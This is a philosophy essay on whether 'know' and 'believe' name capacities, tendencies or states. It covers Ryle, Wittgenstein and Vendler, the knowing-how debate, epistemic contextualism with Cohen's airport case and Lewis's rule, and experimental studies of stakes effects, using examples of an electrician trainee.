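The answer to the employer's question, whether Mira still knows the rule, doesn't change when she falls asleep, even though she is then doing nothing with the rule. In chapter 5 of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle collects many observations of this kind and concludes that "know" and "believe" describe what people are able or inclined to do, rather than hidden events inside them. He also thinks that the two verbs are of different types. If he is right about that, Mira could meet the condition for one but not the other.

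### A capacity verb and a tendency verb

Glass is brittle even if nobody ever strikes it, because being brittle means only that it would break if struck. Philosophers call such a property a *disposition*. Capacities and tendencies are both dispositions. A *capacity* is what a subject would get right under suitable conditions, even if it rarely does. A *tendency* is what a subject regularly does or would do, whether or not it is right. Both differ from an *occurrence*, which is a single dated event, such as Mira's writing her answer. A dog that can howl at the moon may never do it, though any dog that tends to must be able to.

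Ryle classes "know" as a capacity verb of the sort we use for people who can get things right, and "believe" as a tendency verb that implies no success. A trainee may believe that rubber boots make it safe to work on a live socket, and act on this every day, but he can't know it, because it is false.

We ask how someone knows a thing but why he believes it, just as we ask how he ties a clove hitch but why he always ties granny knots. We can beg a person to stop believing something, and he may try, but it makes no sense to beg him to stop knowing it. Beliefs, like loyalties, can be obstinate, wavering or fanatical, but knowledge can't. We also call someone who fakes a skill a charlatan, but someone who fakes a motive or a habit a hypocrite.

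Different things count against knowledge and belief. A man still knows French if he fails to answer when he is asleep, drunk or in a panic, or if a highly technical treatise defeats him, provided he can cope with most ordinary French on most ordinary occasions. What a person does unprompted counts more against a claim that he believes something. Ryle describes a skater who insists that the ice will bear his weight, but who keeps to the edge of the pond, calls his children away from the middle and keeps an eye on the lifebelts. His conduct shows that he has doubts, however often he insists.

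These contrasts are real, but they don't prove that knowing is a capacity. They would also hold if knowing something consisted of believing it, being right and having good grounds, as many philosophers have thought. "How do you know?" would still be the natural question, because the speaker has claimed to be right and the listener wants to hear what put him in a position to be right. "Obstinate" would still suit belief better, because we call people obstinate when they hold on to opinions against the evidence.

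Ryle's account allows that someone can know a thing without believing it, since a capacity does not imply a tendency. The rival account rules this out. John Cook Wilson, an earlier Oxford philosopher, had gone further than Ryle and held that a person who knows something does not believe it. Longworth (2025), in *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*, finds a sharp separation of knowledge from belief in Ryle's writing from 1930 to 1974. One difficulty with this separation is that "She knows the power must be off, but she doesn't believe it" sounds close to a contradiction. Experiments are needed to find out how people ascribe belief in such cases.

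Longworth also offers a reading of Ryle that makes the contrast more precise, by distinguishing a disposition to tell people something from a disposition to tell them something *because it is true*. A child who always says that it is four o'clock will be right twice a day, but only by coincidence. A child who can tell the time bases his answer on where the clock's hands are, so when he gets it right, his disposition explains his success. On this reading, belief resembles the first child's disposition in that whether acting on a belief succeeds depends partly on circumstances independent of the belief.

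### "Now I can go on"

Wittgenstein remarks in section 150 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the grammar of "knows" is closely related to that of "can", "is able to" and "understands". He uses "grammar" to mean roughly how we use a word, including which questions about it make sense. If someone has been in pain since yesterday, we can ask whether the pain was continuous. Someone may also have understood a word since yesterday, but it is odd to ask whether they understood it continuously. It is just as odd to ask whether you know how to play chess all the time or only while making a move, or whether you know the whole of chess during each move.

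Wittgenstein's main example is a pupil learning to write out the series of whole numbers. The teacher guides him at first and then lets him go on alone. One correct attempt in a hundred doesn't show that the pupil has mastered the series. He has to succeed often, but no exact number of successes marks mastery. An imagined objector replies that reaching the hundredth place is only an application of understanding, and that the understanding itself must be a state from which the correct answers come. Wittgenstein answers that the application is still a criterion of understanding, meaning part of how we judge whether someone understands.

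Later the pupil learns to add two, and his exercises go well up to 1000. Asked to continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and he sincerely thinks he is going on in the same way. Each of his earlier answers was correct, and each was an event that happened at a particular time. They are good evidence that he understood the instruction as the teacher did, even though he didn't.

Understanding can seem to be an event because it sometimes comes suddenly. In one example, a man, A, slowly writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B tries to find the rule. B exclaims, "Now I can go on!" Several things might have happened just before. B may have tried out formulas until he found that *n*² + *n* − 1 fitted, giving 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the first term and 25 + 5 − 1 = 29 for the fifth. He may have looked at the differences, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and seen that they grow by 2 each time. Or he may have thought only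 "that's easy!" and continued the series.

None of these events is the understanding. The formula could come into B's head without his understanding it, for example if he had once seen it on a blackboard. Even if we found a further event behind the formula that accompanied every case of understanding, we could still ask why that event should be the understanding. Wittgenstein suggests that the circumstances justify B's exclamation, since B has learned algebra and used such formulas before. The exclamation is more like a signal than a description of something inside him, and we judge whether he gave it correctly by what he does next.

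Even then, if B tries to continue and gets stuck, we may say either that he was wrong to think he could go on or that he could at that moment and now can't. Wittgenstein thinks we will say different things in different cases. The same difficulty arises with a singer who suddenly remembers a tune and then loses it after two bars, and with the trainee who opens one live socket after a perfect exam.

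### "Suddenly she knew"

We do say "Suddenly she knew", however, and "suddenly" normally goes with events. A classification of verbs that the philosopher Zeno Vendler published in 1957 helps with this. *Verbs, Times and Objects* explains how it extends distinctions that Ryle had already drawn. Some verbs can be used to answer the question "What are you doing?" One possible answer is "I am walking". Walking is an *activity*, which goes on for a time without any built-in end. Another is "I am walking to the shops". Walking to the shops is an *accomplishment*, and it is complete only when you arrive. If you stop on the way, you have walked, but you have not walked to the shops.

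"I am knowing" and "I am believing" both sound odd. Vendler classed "know" and "believe" as *state* verbs, which describe conditions that hold over a stretch of time without going on in stages. His *achievement* verbs describe events that happen at an instant, such as reaching a summit or crossing a finishing line. So his classification separates knowing from writing a correct answer but groups it with believing. If Ryle is right that knowing is a capacity and believing a tendency, the evidence has to come from something other than how the two verbs relate to time.

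Longworth gives further tests on which "know" counts as a state verb. "Kim knew for several years that Ryle was born in 1900" is fine. "Kim knew in a few minutes that Ryle was born in 1900" can only mean that she *came* to know it in that time. "Kim smokes" describes a habit, but "Kim knows that Ryle was born in 1900" doesn't.

Vendler's treatment of "see" might suggest that "know" has a second sense, "come to know", which describes an event. He allowed "see" both an instantaneous use, in which seeing a bird is spotting it, and a use for a lasting state, in which a tall man can say that he saw the killer all the time he was in the courtroom. Longworth also describes "know" as sometimes meaning "come to know".

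But the same effect appears with words that nobody would call ambiguous. "The kettle was hot in three minutes" means that it became hot in three minutes, but "hot" doesn't need a second sense for things that have just become hot. The phrase "in three minutes" goes with an event that takes time or marks the end of that time, and here the event is the start of the state. French tends to use one past tense of *savoir* for the state of knowing (*elle savait*) and another for finding out (*elle sut*), but the verb is the same. It therefore seems simpler to say that "suddenly she knew" uses a state verb to report the start of a state. Even if this counts as polysemy, it is a very regular kind, and it doesn't help with Mira's case, because neither her examiner nor her foreman is talking about the moment when she learned the rule.

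Ryle lists "know" with "discover", "solve" and "prove" as a verb that doesn't combine with "erroneously", and he calls such words achievement verbs. He does this to explain why nobody can know something false. Similarly, nobody can win a race unsuccessfully, because we don't call it winning unless the runner comes first, and this doesn't require any runner to be infallible. The comparison concerns success, which a lasting condition can require as well as a momentary one, so it need not put "know" in the wrong class.

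There may still be events in which someone uses what she knows, such as recognising that the power is on. Cook Wilson thought that the knowledge we keep while asleep is a capacity for such acts of "apprehending". Ryle was still close to this view in 1945, when he wrote that a reasoner "is knowing" rules of inference. By 1949 he held that knowledge shows itself in many ways and that no special act of knowing lies behind them. He compared it to hardness, which shows itself when an object resists denting, makes a sharp sound when struck or hurts someone who walks into it.

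Longworth finds this unconvincing, because the resistance to denting explains the other effects and they don't explain it. So a disposition can show itself in many ways and still have one basic exercise. The basic exercise of knowing the rule, if there is one, may be recognising that the power must be off. Mira's exam answer and Tomas's walk to the fuse box could then both depend on that recognition, and we would have no reason to treat one as the real exercise of the knowledge and the other as only a sign of it.

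### What dispositions leave out

Peter Geach raised the best-known objection to dispositional accounts in *Mental Acts* (1957). He argued that we can't say what behaviour goes with a belief until we also know what the person wants. Someone who believes that it is about to rain will usually look for shelter. But Samuel Johnson once stood bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter market as a penance, and Geach imagined him waiting there for the shower to start. Anyone who didn't know what he wanted would not think he was behaving like someone who expected rain. Behaviour also depends on the person's other beliefs. A trainee who believes that the power must be off before he opens a socket will still open a live one if he believes that somebody has already turned the power off.

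The objection is serious for anyone who hopes to translate "She believes it" into a list of statements about what she would do that contains no mental words. Each statement would have to mention her wants and her other beliefs, and translating those would bring in further beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether Ryle hoped for such a translation. A blog post, *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012), describes two opposed readings. Jason Stanley takes Ryle to identify each mental capacity with a long and complex set of purely physical dispositions, while Julia Tanney denies that he was a behaviourist of any sort.

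The book gives Tanney some support. When Ryle describes believing that the ice is thin, he includes shuddering and dwelling on imagined disasters along with skating warily. He also says that someone who *knows* it is thin will act in these ways if he cares whether it is thin. Geach demanded exactly this condition about caring. Later philosophers made the dependence on desire explicit by describing beliefs and desires together. On one such account, a belief disposes people to do what would satisfy their desires if the belief were true. This account mentions other states of mind, but we can still hold that belief is a tendency. It does mean that we can't infer Mira's beliefs from a single opened socket without assuming that she wanted to avoid a shock, hadn't been told that the circuit was dead and had her mind on the job.

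The other main objection is that a disposition needs something to explain it. Sugar is soluble even while it sits dry in its packet, and it seems that something about the sugar now must make this true. Ryle thought this demand was a mistake. In his view, "John Doe knows French" works like a season ticket for inferences. It entitles us to move from "He has read the telegram" to "He has understood it", and it doesn't report a hidden process. If we needed a hidden process to justify that inference, we would need another to justify inferring the first. And we would use the hidden process only to make predictions that we already make without it.

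This is a good reply to someone who thinks that John Doe must be silently speaking French all day, but a weaker one to someone like the Australian philosopher David Armstrong, who held that a disposition depends on a lasting state of the thing that has it, such as the arrangement of its molecules. Cooks could already predict that sugar would dissolve in water, but chemistry explained why it does and wax doesn't, and let chemists predict what untested substances would do.

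For centuries before anyone knew this chemistry, people could truly say that sugar was soluble, so the chemistry can't be part of what "soluble" means. Wittgenstein makes a related point about knowing the alphabet. If we call this knowledge a state of some apparatus, perhaps the brain, we ought to be able to check for it both by what the apparatus does and by how it is built. Ordinary speakers use only the first check. This counts against treating "knows" as a word for a brain state, but it doesn't show that there is no such state or that scientists could never find the second check.

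A state of Mira's brain might make "Mira knows the rule" true without being what the sentence means. If the same state leads her to write the correct sentence in the exam and, on good days, to reach for the switch at work, then both the exam and the job provide evidence of it. But one state may lead her to write the sentence and a separate one to reach for the switch. We would then have grounds for crediting her with two abilities instead of the one we had assumed.

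### Knowing how and knowing that

Someone who suspects that Mira has one of two abilities might put it in the traditional way, by saying that she knows *that* the power must be off but doesn't know *how* to work safely. In his chapter *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle attacks the idea that the second kind of knowledge comes from the first, which he calls the intellectualist legend. According to the legend, to do something intelligently is to do two things, first considering a suitable rule and then carrying it out. A chef, for example, recites the recipe to himself and then cooks.

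Ryle argues that the legend leads to an infinite regress. People can consider rules well or badly. A hero about to rescue a drowning man could consider thousands of rules, and it would be stupid of him to call to mind a recipe, so his considering has to be intelligent too. But if every intelligent act needs an earlier act of intelligent considering, this one needs another before it, and nobody could ever begin. Applying the rule raises the same problem. A rule is general and can't mention every detail of the situation, so applying it takes good sense, which is why a soldier doesn't become a shrewd general just by agreeing with Clausewitz. If that good sense came from a further rule, applying the further rule would take good sense as well.

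In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson accept that people rarely consider rules before they act, but deny that this separates knowing how from knowing that. In an example they borrow from Carl Ginet, you leave a room using your knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, without saying anything to yourself about knobs. If people can use knowledge-that without first considering it, no regress arises. The regress argument therefore refutes the legend that people recite recipes to themselves before acting, but knowing how could still be a kind of knowing that.

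Their positive case begins with grammar. "She knows how to open the socket" looks like "She knows where to find the fuse box" and "She knows whom to ask". Knowing where to find the fuse box is knowing, of some place, that the fuse box is there. So knowing how to open the socket should be knowing, of some way of opening it, that this is a way for her to do it. One difficulty is that you can watch a cyclist, point, and know that *that* is a way to ride a bicycle without knowing how to ride one. Stanley and Williamson reply that the knower must think of the way in a practical manner, as someone who can ride thinks of riding.

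Critics suspect that this practical manner of thinking is just the ability Ryle described, since it is hard to explain without mentioning what the person can do. The argument from grammar also depends on the language. Ian Rumfitt pointed out that French speakers say *il sait nager*, literally "he knows to swim", with no word for "how". Still, Stanley and Williamson have shown that the regress argument needs a premise that a defender of knowledge-that can reject. Ryle's point about application holds up better, because someone can know that a rule is true without being any good at seeing when it applies.

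They also argue that knowing how can't be the same thing as having an ability, because people can have either without the other. A ski instructor may know how to do a stunt that she has never been able to do. A master pianist who loses both arms in an accident still knows how to play. In the other direction, John Bengson and Marc Moffett imagine a novice skater, Irina, who is completely wrong about how to do a jump called the Salchow. A neurological condition makes her body perform the correct movements whenever she tries to do the jump her way. She can reliably do the jump, but it seems wrong to say that she knows how to.

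The pianist is the easiest of these cases for Ryle's side. She has lost the means of using her skill, but she might be said to keep the skill itself, as she does when there is no piano in the room. How far this reply works depends on what we mean when we say a person "can" do something. The instructor is harder because she never had the skill, though Ryle would probably call her a brilliant theorist of the stunt, as he does a boxer who understands fighting but loses. Ryle also has a reply to Irina's case, since he never took knowing how to be just reliable success. A good clock keeps time and a well-trained circus seal performs its tricks perfectly, but he doesn't call either intelligent, because meeting a standard isn't enough. The performer has to apply the standard, which involves noticing and correcting mistakes.

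### One type or two?

Ryle would test whether "knows" changes its logical type by checking which questions and inferences it allows in the examiner's remark and in the foreman's. In both, we can ask whether Mira still knows the rule and how she came to know it. Both men would say that she knows it, or doesn't, even while she is asleep. Neither could say that she "is knowing" it at the moment, and both would stop using the word if the rule turned out to be false. These checks show no sign that "knows" has two types. The exam answer and the opened socket are both events, but the two men use them as evidence for or against the same sort of thing, which is not an event.

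The examiner and the foreman may have different capacities in mind. "Knows the rule" doesn't specify whether Mira can state it or apply it, and Ryle speaks of knowing the rules of chess "in the executive way". But these would be two capacities just as reading music and playing the piano are, and nobody thinks that "can" changes its logical type between those. Stanley and Williamson would say that the examiner and the foreman are both talking about knowledge of a truth. So whichever side is right about knowing how, one man is ascribing the same type of thing that the other is denying.

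"Believes" may be different. If it is a tendency verb, what Mira does when nobody is asking her questions bears more directly on whether she believes the rule than on whether she knows it. This would explain why it is harder to say that she believes the rule than that she knows it. A single lapse doesn't refute a tendency either, since a dog that tends to howl at the moon can still be quiet one night.

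Ryle does not separate capacities from tendencies as cleanly as his classification suggests. He says that a student who can only recite a law hasn't learned it, and that the student must be "able and ready" to apply it. Being able is a capacity, but being ready sounds more like a tendency. If knowing a rule requires only the ability to apply it, the foreman has to show that Mira couldn't have acted on it that day, and her failure to act on it is weak evidence of that. If knowing also requires readiness, his case is much stronger. The two men can therefore disagree about what knowing a rule requires, even though both take knowing to be a lasting condition.

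The foreman could find out more by watching Mira while somebody else does the work. Ryle's young chess player shows that he knows the rules partly by protesting when his opponent breaks them. If Mira stops a colleague who is about to open a live socket, she can apply the rule, and her own lapse probably came from haste. If she notices nothing wrong, the foreman's doubts look better founded.

We need to know whether Tomas has a skill or only a habit. Ryle says each performance of a mere habit is a copy of the last, whereas someone with a skill adjusts to what he finds. Nobody can tell the two apart while the fuse box is correctly labelled. But suppose Tomas turns off the switch marked "kitchen" and the lamp plugged into the kitchen socket stays on. Whatever he wrote in the exam, he understands what the trip to the fuse box is for if he goes back to look for the right switch, but not if he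 picks up his screwdriver.

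## Whether "knows" varies with context

An electrician who has switched off a circuit may tell a customer, "I know it's dead." If a colleague who is about to touch the wires asks, "Do you *know* it's dead?", he may answer, "Not until I've tested it." He has the same evidence both times, and both answers sound right. *Contextualism* is the view that both can be true, because what "knows" requires depends on the speaker's context. *Invariantism* is the view that what "knows" expresses does not depend on that context. If contextualism is right, Mira's examiner and her foreman might both be right too, without "knows" having a second sense or a second logical type.

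According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology*, contextualism developed mainly in response to scepticism. You seem to know that you have hands, but you don't seem to know that you aren't a bodiless brain in a vat, fed with electrical signals, because everything would look the same if you were. Yet it is hard to see how you could know that you have hands without also knowing that you aren't a bodiless brain. Contextualists reply that sceptics raise the standard for "knows" by bringing up the vat. "You don't know that you have hands" can then be true when a sceptic says it in a seminar, even though "I know that I have hands" is true when you say it at breakfast. Keith DeRose, a leading contextualist, accepts that this reply would look ad hoc if the standard never changed outside philosophy, so contextualists also need everyday cases.

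### The airport case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) quotes a well-known case that Stewart Cohen published in 1999. Mary and John are at the Los Angeles airport, considering a flight to New York, and have to meet an important business contact at the Chicago airport. They overhear someone ask a passenger called Smith whether he knows if the flight stops in Chicago. Smith looks at the itinerary from his travel agent and says he knows it does. Mary points out that the itinerary could contain a misprint, or that the airline could have changed the schedule at the last minute. She and John agree that Smith doesn't really know, and decide to ask the airline.

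If Mary and John's standard applies to everyone, Smith's claim is false, and so are many other everyday claims, since we often rely on evidence no better than a printed itinerary. If Smith's standard applies to everyone, Mary and John ought to be able to say, "Smith knows that the flight stops in Chicago, but we still need to check." Cohen finds it hard to make sense of that remark. He concludes that each side speaks truly by the standard of its own conversation.

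Smith learns and forgets nothing between his claim and Mary and John's denial. Contextualists attribute the difference entirely to the people talking about him. Mary and John have more at stake than Smith does, and they have also mentioned ways he could be wrong. The case doesn't show which of these differences matters.

### Lewis's rule

David Lewis proposed in 1996 that a person S knows that *p* if and only if S's evidence eliminates every possibility in which *p* is false, except those that we are properly ignoring. Evidence eliminates a possibility when S would not have that evidence if the possibility were real.

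We can apply the rule to three possibilities in which the flight doesn't stop in Chicago. In the first, it stops in Denver and the itinerary says so. In the second, the itinerary contains a misprint. In the third, the airline changed the route after the agent printed the itinerary. Smith sees the word "Chicago" on his itinerary, which eliminates the first possibility. It doesn't eliminate the other two, because in both the itinerary would look exactly as it does now.

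"S knows that *p*" is true in a conversation exactly when the speakers are properly ignoring every possibility in which *p* is false and which S's evidence leaves open. For Smith, those possibilities are the misprint and the late change. Nobody in his conversation is thinking about either, so both are properly ignored and his claim is true. Lewis adds that speakers must be ignoring a possibility to be properly ignoring it. Once Mary mentions the misprint and the late change, the speakers in her conversation are no longer ignoring them, so "Smith knows" is false there.

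"Knows" keeps one meaning in the sense that the same rule applies in both conversations, but Smith and Mary use it to make claims about different sets of alternatives. Smith claims that his evidence rules out every alternative except misprints and late changes, and Mary denies that it rules out misprints and late changes too, so both can be right. The word "every" works the same way in ordinary speech. When a teacher on a school trip says that everyone is on the bus, she means everyone on the trip.

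Lewis wrote that thinking hard about error "destroys" knowledge, which makes it sound as if Mary could take something away from Smith by talking about him. Ichikawa, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on contextualism, objects that this confuses the word with what it stands for. "Tomorrow" will stand for a different day when we use it tomorrow, but the days themselves don't change. Likewise, when Mary starts to speak, Smith's evidence and beliefs stay the same, and only the condition people express with "knows" changes.

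But the carefully stated view allows some strange remarks. Mary could tell Smith, "What you said was true, but you don't know that the flight stops in Chicago." Nikola Kompa, who discusses a similar example, calls this an unpleasant consequence. Lewis's rule also lets anyone raise the standard just by mentioning a far-fetched possibility. Michael Blome-Tillmann has suggested that the standard depends instead on what the speakers take for granted in their conversation. Mary's remark about misprints would then not raise the standard if she and John went on treating the itinerary as accurate.

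### Other verdicts on Smith

*Subject-sensitive invariantism* is the view that whether someone knows depends partly on what is at stake for that person. If little depends on the stop for Smith, he knows about it, and Mary and John are wrong to say he doesn't. They could still truly say that they themselves don't know, even if they had the same itinerary. This view is more convincing when the speaker and the subject are the same person. In Cohen's case they are different people, and the view has to explain why a false remark about Smith seems true.

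Jonathan Schaffer's *contrastivism* allows Smith and Mary both to be right. On this view, to know something is always to know it *rather than* something else. Smith knows that the flight stops in Chicago rather than Denver, but he doesn't know that it stops there rather than flying straight to New York because of a late change. We usually leave the contrast unspoken, and the conversation supplies it. Schaffer and Knobe (2012) point out in *Contrastive Knowledge Surveyed* that on this account "knows" always stands for the same relation between a person, a fact and a contrast. Contrastivism therefore gives "knows" a different logical type from the one its grammar suggests, but the type is the same in Smith's remark and in Mary's.

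John MacFarlane's *relativism* makes the truth of a claim about knowledge depend on the standards of whoever is assessing it. Smith's claim is true by his standard and false by Mary's. This explains why Mary seems to contradict Smith, whereas a contextualist has to say that she doesn't, because she and Smith are making different claims. But it is hard to accept that a single statement can be true for one listener and false for another, with no further question about which listener is right.

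Other invariantists hold that Smith knows and try to explain why people deny it. Patrick Rysiew argues that by saying "Smith knows", Mary would suggest that his evidence is good enough to settle her worry. It isn't, so she denies that he knows, and her denial seems true because what it conveys is true. Schaffer and Knobe doubt that this fully explains her denial. Suppose Ben says, correctly but without evidence, that Carl is in Mexico. We may think less of Ben for misleadingly suggesting that he has evidence, but we don't usually disagree that Carl is in Mexico. Similarly, a misleading suggestion would give Mary a reason to avoid saying that Smith knows, but not a reason to say that he doesn't.

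Kent Bach has a simpler explanation. Saying that Smith knows the flight stops in Chicago would commit Mary to its stopping there, and she isn't sure that it does. She also thinks that nobody has established it yet, and Smith has no evidence that she lacks. So she has to deny that he knows. Jennifer Nagel adds that people tend to project their own concerns onto others. Mary would look for more evidence before making up her mind, so Smith seems hasty to her.

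Bach's explanation works well for Smith but not for Mira. Her foreman has no doubt that the power must be off before anyone opens a socket, so doubt about the rule isn't why he says she doesn't know it.

### "Knows" compared with "tall" and "flat"

Jason Stanley objects to the view that the standard for "knows" varies, because the word doesn't behave like others whose standards vary, such as "tall". One person can be very tall, or taller than another. We do say that Smith knows something "very well", but "very" doesn't seem to measure how far he exceeds a standard for knowing, as it does with "tall". Cohen had argued that "knows" gets its context-sensitivity from "justified", which does come in degrees. But even if knowing requires justification, it could require the same amount in every context.

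This counts against treating "knows" like "tall". It is a weaker objection to Lewis's view, because his rule depends on "every", which doesn't come in degrees either. The linguist Barbara Partee agrees with Stanley that "knows" is unlike "tall", but thinks other context-sensitive words may be better models. Stanley also argues that "knows" doesn't behave like "I" and "here", or like relational words such as "enemy". Contextualists have not agreed on a model.

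John Hawthorne thinks that speakers show they are aware of a word's context-sensitivity by clarifying what they meant when someone challenges them, and that we have few ways of doing this with "know". If you say that Kansas is flat and I point to a small rise ahead, you can explain that you only meant that there are very few mountains, rather than take back what you said or stubbornly repeat it. But when someone asks Smith about misprints, he is more likely to say "Well, I suppose I don't know" than "I only meant that I know it by the standards of people reading itineraries."

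Peter Ludlow disagrees that such clarifications are rare. He searched the web and found phrases such as "by objective standards" and "with some certainty" alongside "know". These show that people talk about standards when they talk about knowing, but speakers may be adding information that the verb leaves out, so the phrases don't establish that the standard is part of what "know" expresses.

Stephen Schiffer raises a related objection. If "knows" worked as contextualists say, Mary would not be contradicting Smith, but almost everyone thinks that she is. He finds it implausible that speakers could be so confused by their own words. Cohen replies that we make similar mistakes with "flat". If somebody points out enough tiny bumps, we may wonder whether anything is really flat. We may then feel that we were wrong to call Kansas flat, although we have only changed the standard. In another example,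 from Thomas Hofweber, many people who call August a summer month never think about hemispheres, although it is a summer month only in the northern one.

Once someone explains these points about "flat" and "summer", people readily accept them and the apparent disagreement disappears. But many people who hear the contextualist account of Smith and Mary still think the two disagree. Cohen suggests that we resist the account because we value knowledge more than flatness and don't like to hear that most of what we call knowledge falls short of our highest standards. That might explain why the account disappoints us, but it doesn't explain why we can't see that it is true.

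A better reply, from DeRose, is that every theory has to say that many people are mistaken. Some people think that the sceptic's conclusion contradicts our everyday claims to know things, and others think that it doesn't, so one group must be wrong about what "knows" means. But contextualists have a further problem, because their evidence is that speakers adjust their use of "knows" to suit the context. Contextualists must therefore say that speakers are aware enough of the changing standard to make these adjustments, but not aware enough to recognise it when somebody describes it.

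### The claim that "knows" has several senses

One could also explain the case of Smith and Mary by giving "knows" two senses. In 1952 the philosopher Norman Malcolm argued that the word has a strong, philosophical sense and a weak, ordinary one. On this view "knows" would be polysemous rather than context-sensitive, and a speaker could choose either sense in any conversation.

Stanley doubts that other languages have separate words for such senses. Satta, who favours a polysemy theory of "knows", answers with an example from Descartes, who used different Latin words for two things that English translators may call "knowledge". Descartes says that an atheist can clearly know (*cognoscere*) that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. But he denies that this is true *scientia*, because the atheist can't be certain that he isn't deceived even about what seems most evident.

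Both Latin words apply to the same theorem, so the example concerns knowing that something is so. But it comes from a philosopher who was deliberately setting an unusually high standard, and specialists often give ordinary words technical meanings. The evidence would be stronger if Latin speakers had needed two verbs to discuss everyday subjects such as itineraries.

Satta also argues that we don't need evidence from other languages, because "know" is a common English verb and he thinks the behaviour of such verbs supports a polysemy theory. Common verbs do tend to collect senses, as "take" and "run" have. This makes it likely that "know" has more than one sense, but it doesn't show which senses those are, and it gives us no reason to expect a strong sense and a weak sense that both apply to facts.

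French *savoir* and *connaître* are a more familiar pair, and German has *wissen* and *kennen*. French speakers use *savoir* for knowing that the flight stops in Chicago, and *connaître* for knowing Smith or Chicago. This may be evidence that "know" has one sense for facts and another for acquaintance with people and places. But French speakers would use *savoir* for both Smith's claim and Mary's denial, so the pair is not evidence that "know" has two senses when applied to facts.

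"Mira knows the rule" is less straightforward, because its object is a noun. French would normally use *elle connaît la règle* for this, but *elle sait que* for "she knows that the power must be off". An English speaker could switch between the two meanings without noticing. A person can be familiar with a rule without accepting it, as with a superstition. But the examiner and the foreman could both use the same French sentence, whichever they chose, and they would still disagree about Mira.

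### Experiments on stakes

Most experiments use versions of a story by DeRose. A man wants to deposit a cheque on a Friday afternoon, but the queue at the bank is long. He considers coming back on Saturday, because the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the low-stakes version, it doesn't matter when he deposits the money. In the high-stakes version, an important cheque he has written will bounce unless the money is in his account by Monday. DeRose expected almost everyone to accept "I know it'll be open" in the first version and "I don't know" in the second.

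Schaffer and Knobe review several early studies that failed to find this pattern. Joshua May and colleagues separately varied the stakes and whether a possible mistake was mentioned, then asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a character, Hannah, knew the bank would be open. People in every group tended to agree that she knew. Average agreement was 5.33 with low stakes and no mention of a mistake, and 4.60 with high stakes and a possible mistake mentioned. Raising the stakes had a very small effect, and mentioning the mistake had no significant effect.

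DeRose objected to the design of some of these studies. He thought the characters had to say "I know" or "I don't know" themselves, and participants should then judge whether the statement was true. Turri, in *Epistemic Contextualism*, ran such a test with 201 people in the United States. They tended to accept both "I know" in the low-stakes story (average 5.02 out of 7) and "I don't know" in the high-stakes one (4.36), as DeRose had predicted.

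Turri then tested whether the stakes were responsible. He gave another 199 people a story that didn't mention stakes and varied only whether the man said he knew. They agreed with him about equally when he said he did (4.58) and when he said he didn't (4.49). People apparently tend to believe what others say about their own minds, which is enough to produce DeRose's pattern.

In a third experiment, with 202 people, the man made no claim about whether he knew. Participants rated how far they agreed that he should say "Yes, I do know" if he wanted to speak truly. Average agreement was 4.79 with low stakes and 4.64 with high stakes, not a significant difference. Finally, Turri asked 99 people how strong evidence has to be, from 1 to 10, for someone to know that the bank will be open. The average answer was 8.31 with low stakes and 8.62 with high stakes, again not a significant difference. He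 repeated all four experiments with a story about a direct flight to Chicago, based on Cohen's case, and found the same overall pattern. The difference in required evidence was slightly larger there (8.59 against 9.08) but still not significant by the usual test.

Turri also found that participants in his first experiment thought the man's evidence was worse and his belief weaker when the stakes were high. He takes this to show that people can change their minds about whether someone knows without changing their standard for knowledge. The result about evidence is not very secure, since it was not significant in the flight story. The result about belief seems to come mostly from the man's own words. Participants were much less inclined to say he believed the bank would be open when he said "I don't know", even if the story didn't mention stakes. When he didn't say this, the stakes barely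 affected how they judged his belief.

*Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, by Rose, Machery and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments, with answers from 4,504 people at nineteen sites in fifteen countries. In both versions the man says "I know" and his wife raises the same doubt, so only the stakes differ. The researchers also checked whether participants had noticed how important the deposit was. Among the 3,530 who had, 85% accepted the man's claim when the stakes were low and 82% when they were high. That difference of three percentage points is tiny, though it can be statistically significant in a sample of this size. Taken individually, only Spain, the United Kingdom and Japan showed a significant difference, and it was small in each.

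The participants might have been taking Bob's word for it, as Turri's were. Rose and colleagues therefore also asked them to choose whether Bob knows, or thinks he knows but doesn't actually know. This made a much bigger difference than the stakes did, as the share who said that he knew fell to 63% with low stakes and 58% with high stakes. Many people will apparently accept "I know" from someone they think doesn't actually know. This is a reason to be careful with any experiment that uses only one question about "knows".

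Schaffer and Knobe found much larger effects when they changed the contrast. In their story, a thief, Peter, steals some rubies from a jeweller's shop. A detective, Mary, finds his fingerprints on the safe and sees him on video forcing it open, but she has no evidence about what he took. A reporter then writes, "Mary now knows that Peter stole the rubies." The evidence and the reporter's sentence were the same for all 200 participants, but some were told that everyone was asking who stole the rubies, and the others that everyone was asking what Peter stole. Average agreement with the sentence was 5.24 out of 7 in the first group and 2.97 in the second.

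This is the best experimental evidence for some form of context-sensitivity, but it doesn't establish it. Mary has no evidence that Peter took rubies, so an invariantist can say that the sentence is always false, and that people who are wondering who the thief was may overlook the word "rubies". Schaffer and Knobe reply with another bank story, in which no part of the sentence is easy to overlook. Sarah, in the car with Hannah, says that banks sometimes change their hours and that her brother once got into trouble when his bank closed on a Saturday. Agreement that Hannah knew the bank would be open fell from 5.54 to 3.05, again with 200 participants. The researchers told everyone that Hannah was as confident as before, but they didn't say whether the bank would be open. The brother's story may have made participants doubt that it would be, in which case they would deny that Hannah knew, whatever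 their standard.

Stakes do affect people's answers when researchers ask a different kind of question. Ángel Pinillos told people about a student called Peter checking a paper for typing errors. He asked how many times Peter has to proofread it before he *knows* there are no errors. The median answer was two when errors didn't matter much and five when they mattered a lot. Wesley Buckwalter and Schaffer found that the effect remained when they replaced "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or even "hopes". They attribute it to "has to", because how often Peter has to check depends on why he is checking.

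Later work has confirmed that the result depends on the question. *A Puzzle about Knowledge Ascriptions* reports a study of seventeen populations in eleven countries, speaking fourteen languages. The researchers found no effect of stakes when they described someone's evidence and asked whether that person knew, but they did find one when they asked how much more evidence the person would need. According to *The Stakes Effect* (2025), the experimental data are "inconclusive at best", and some results support each of the main theories.

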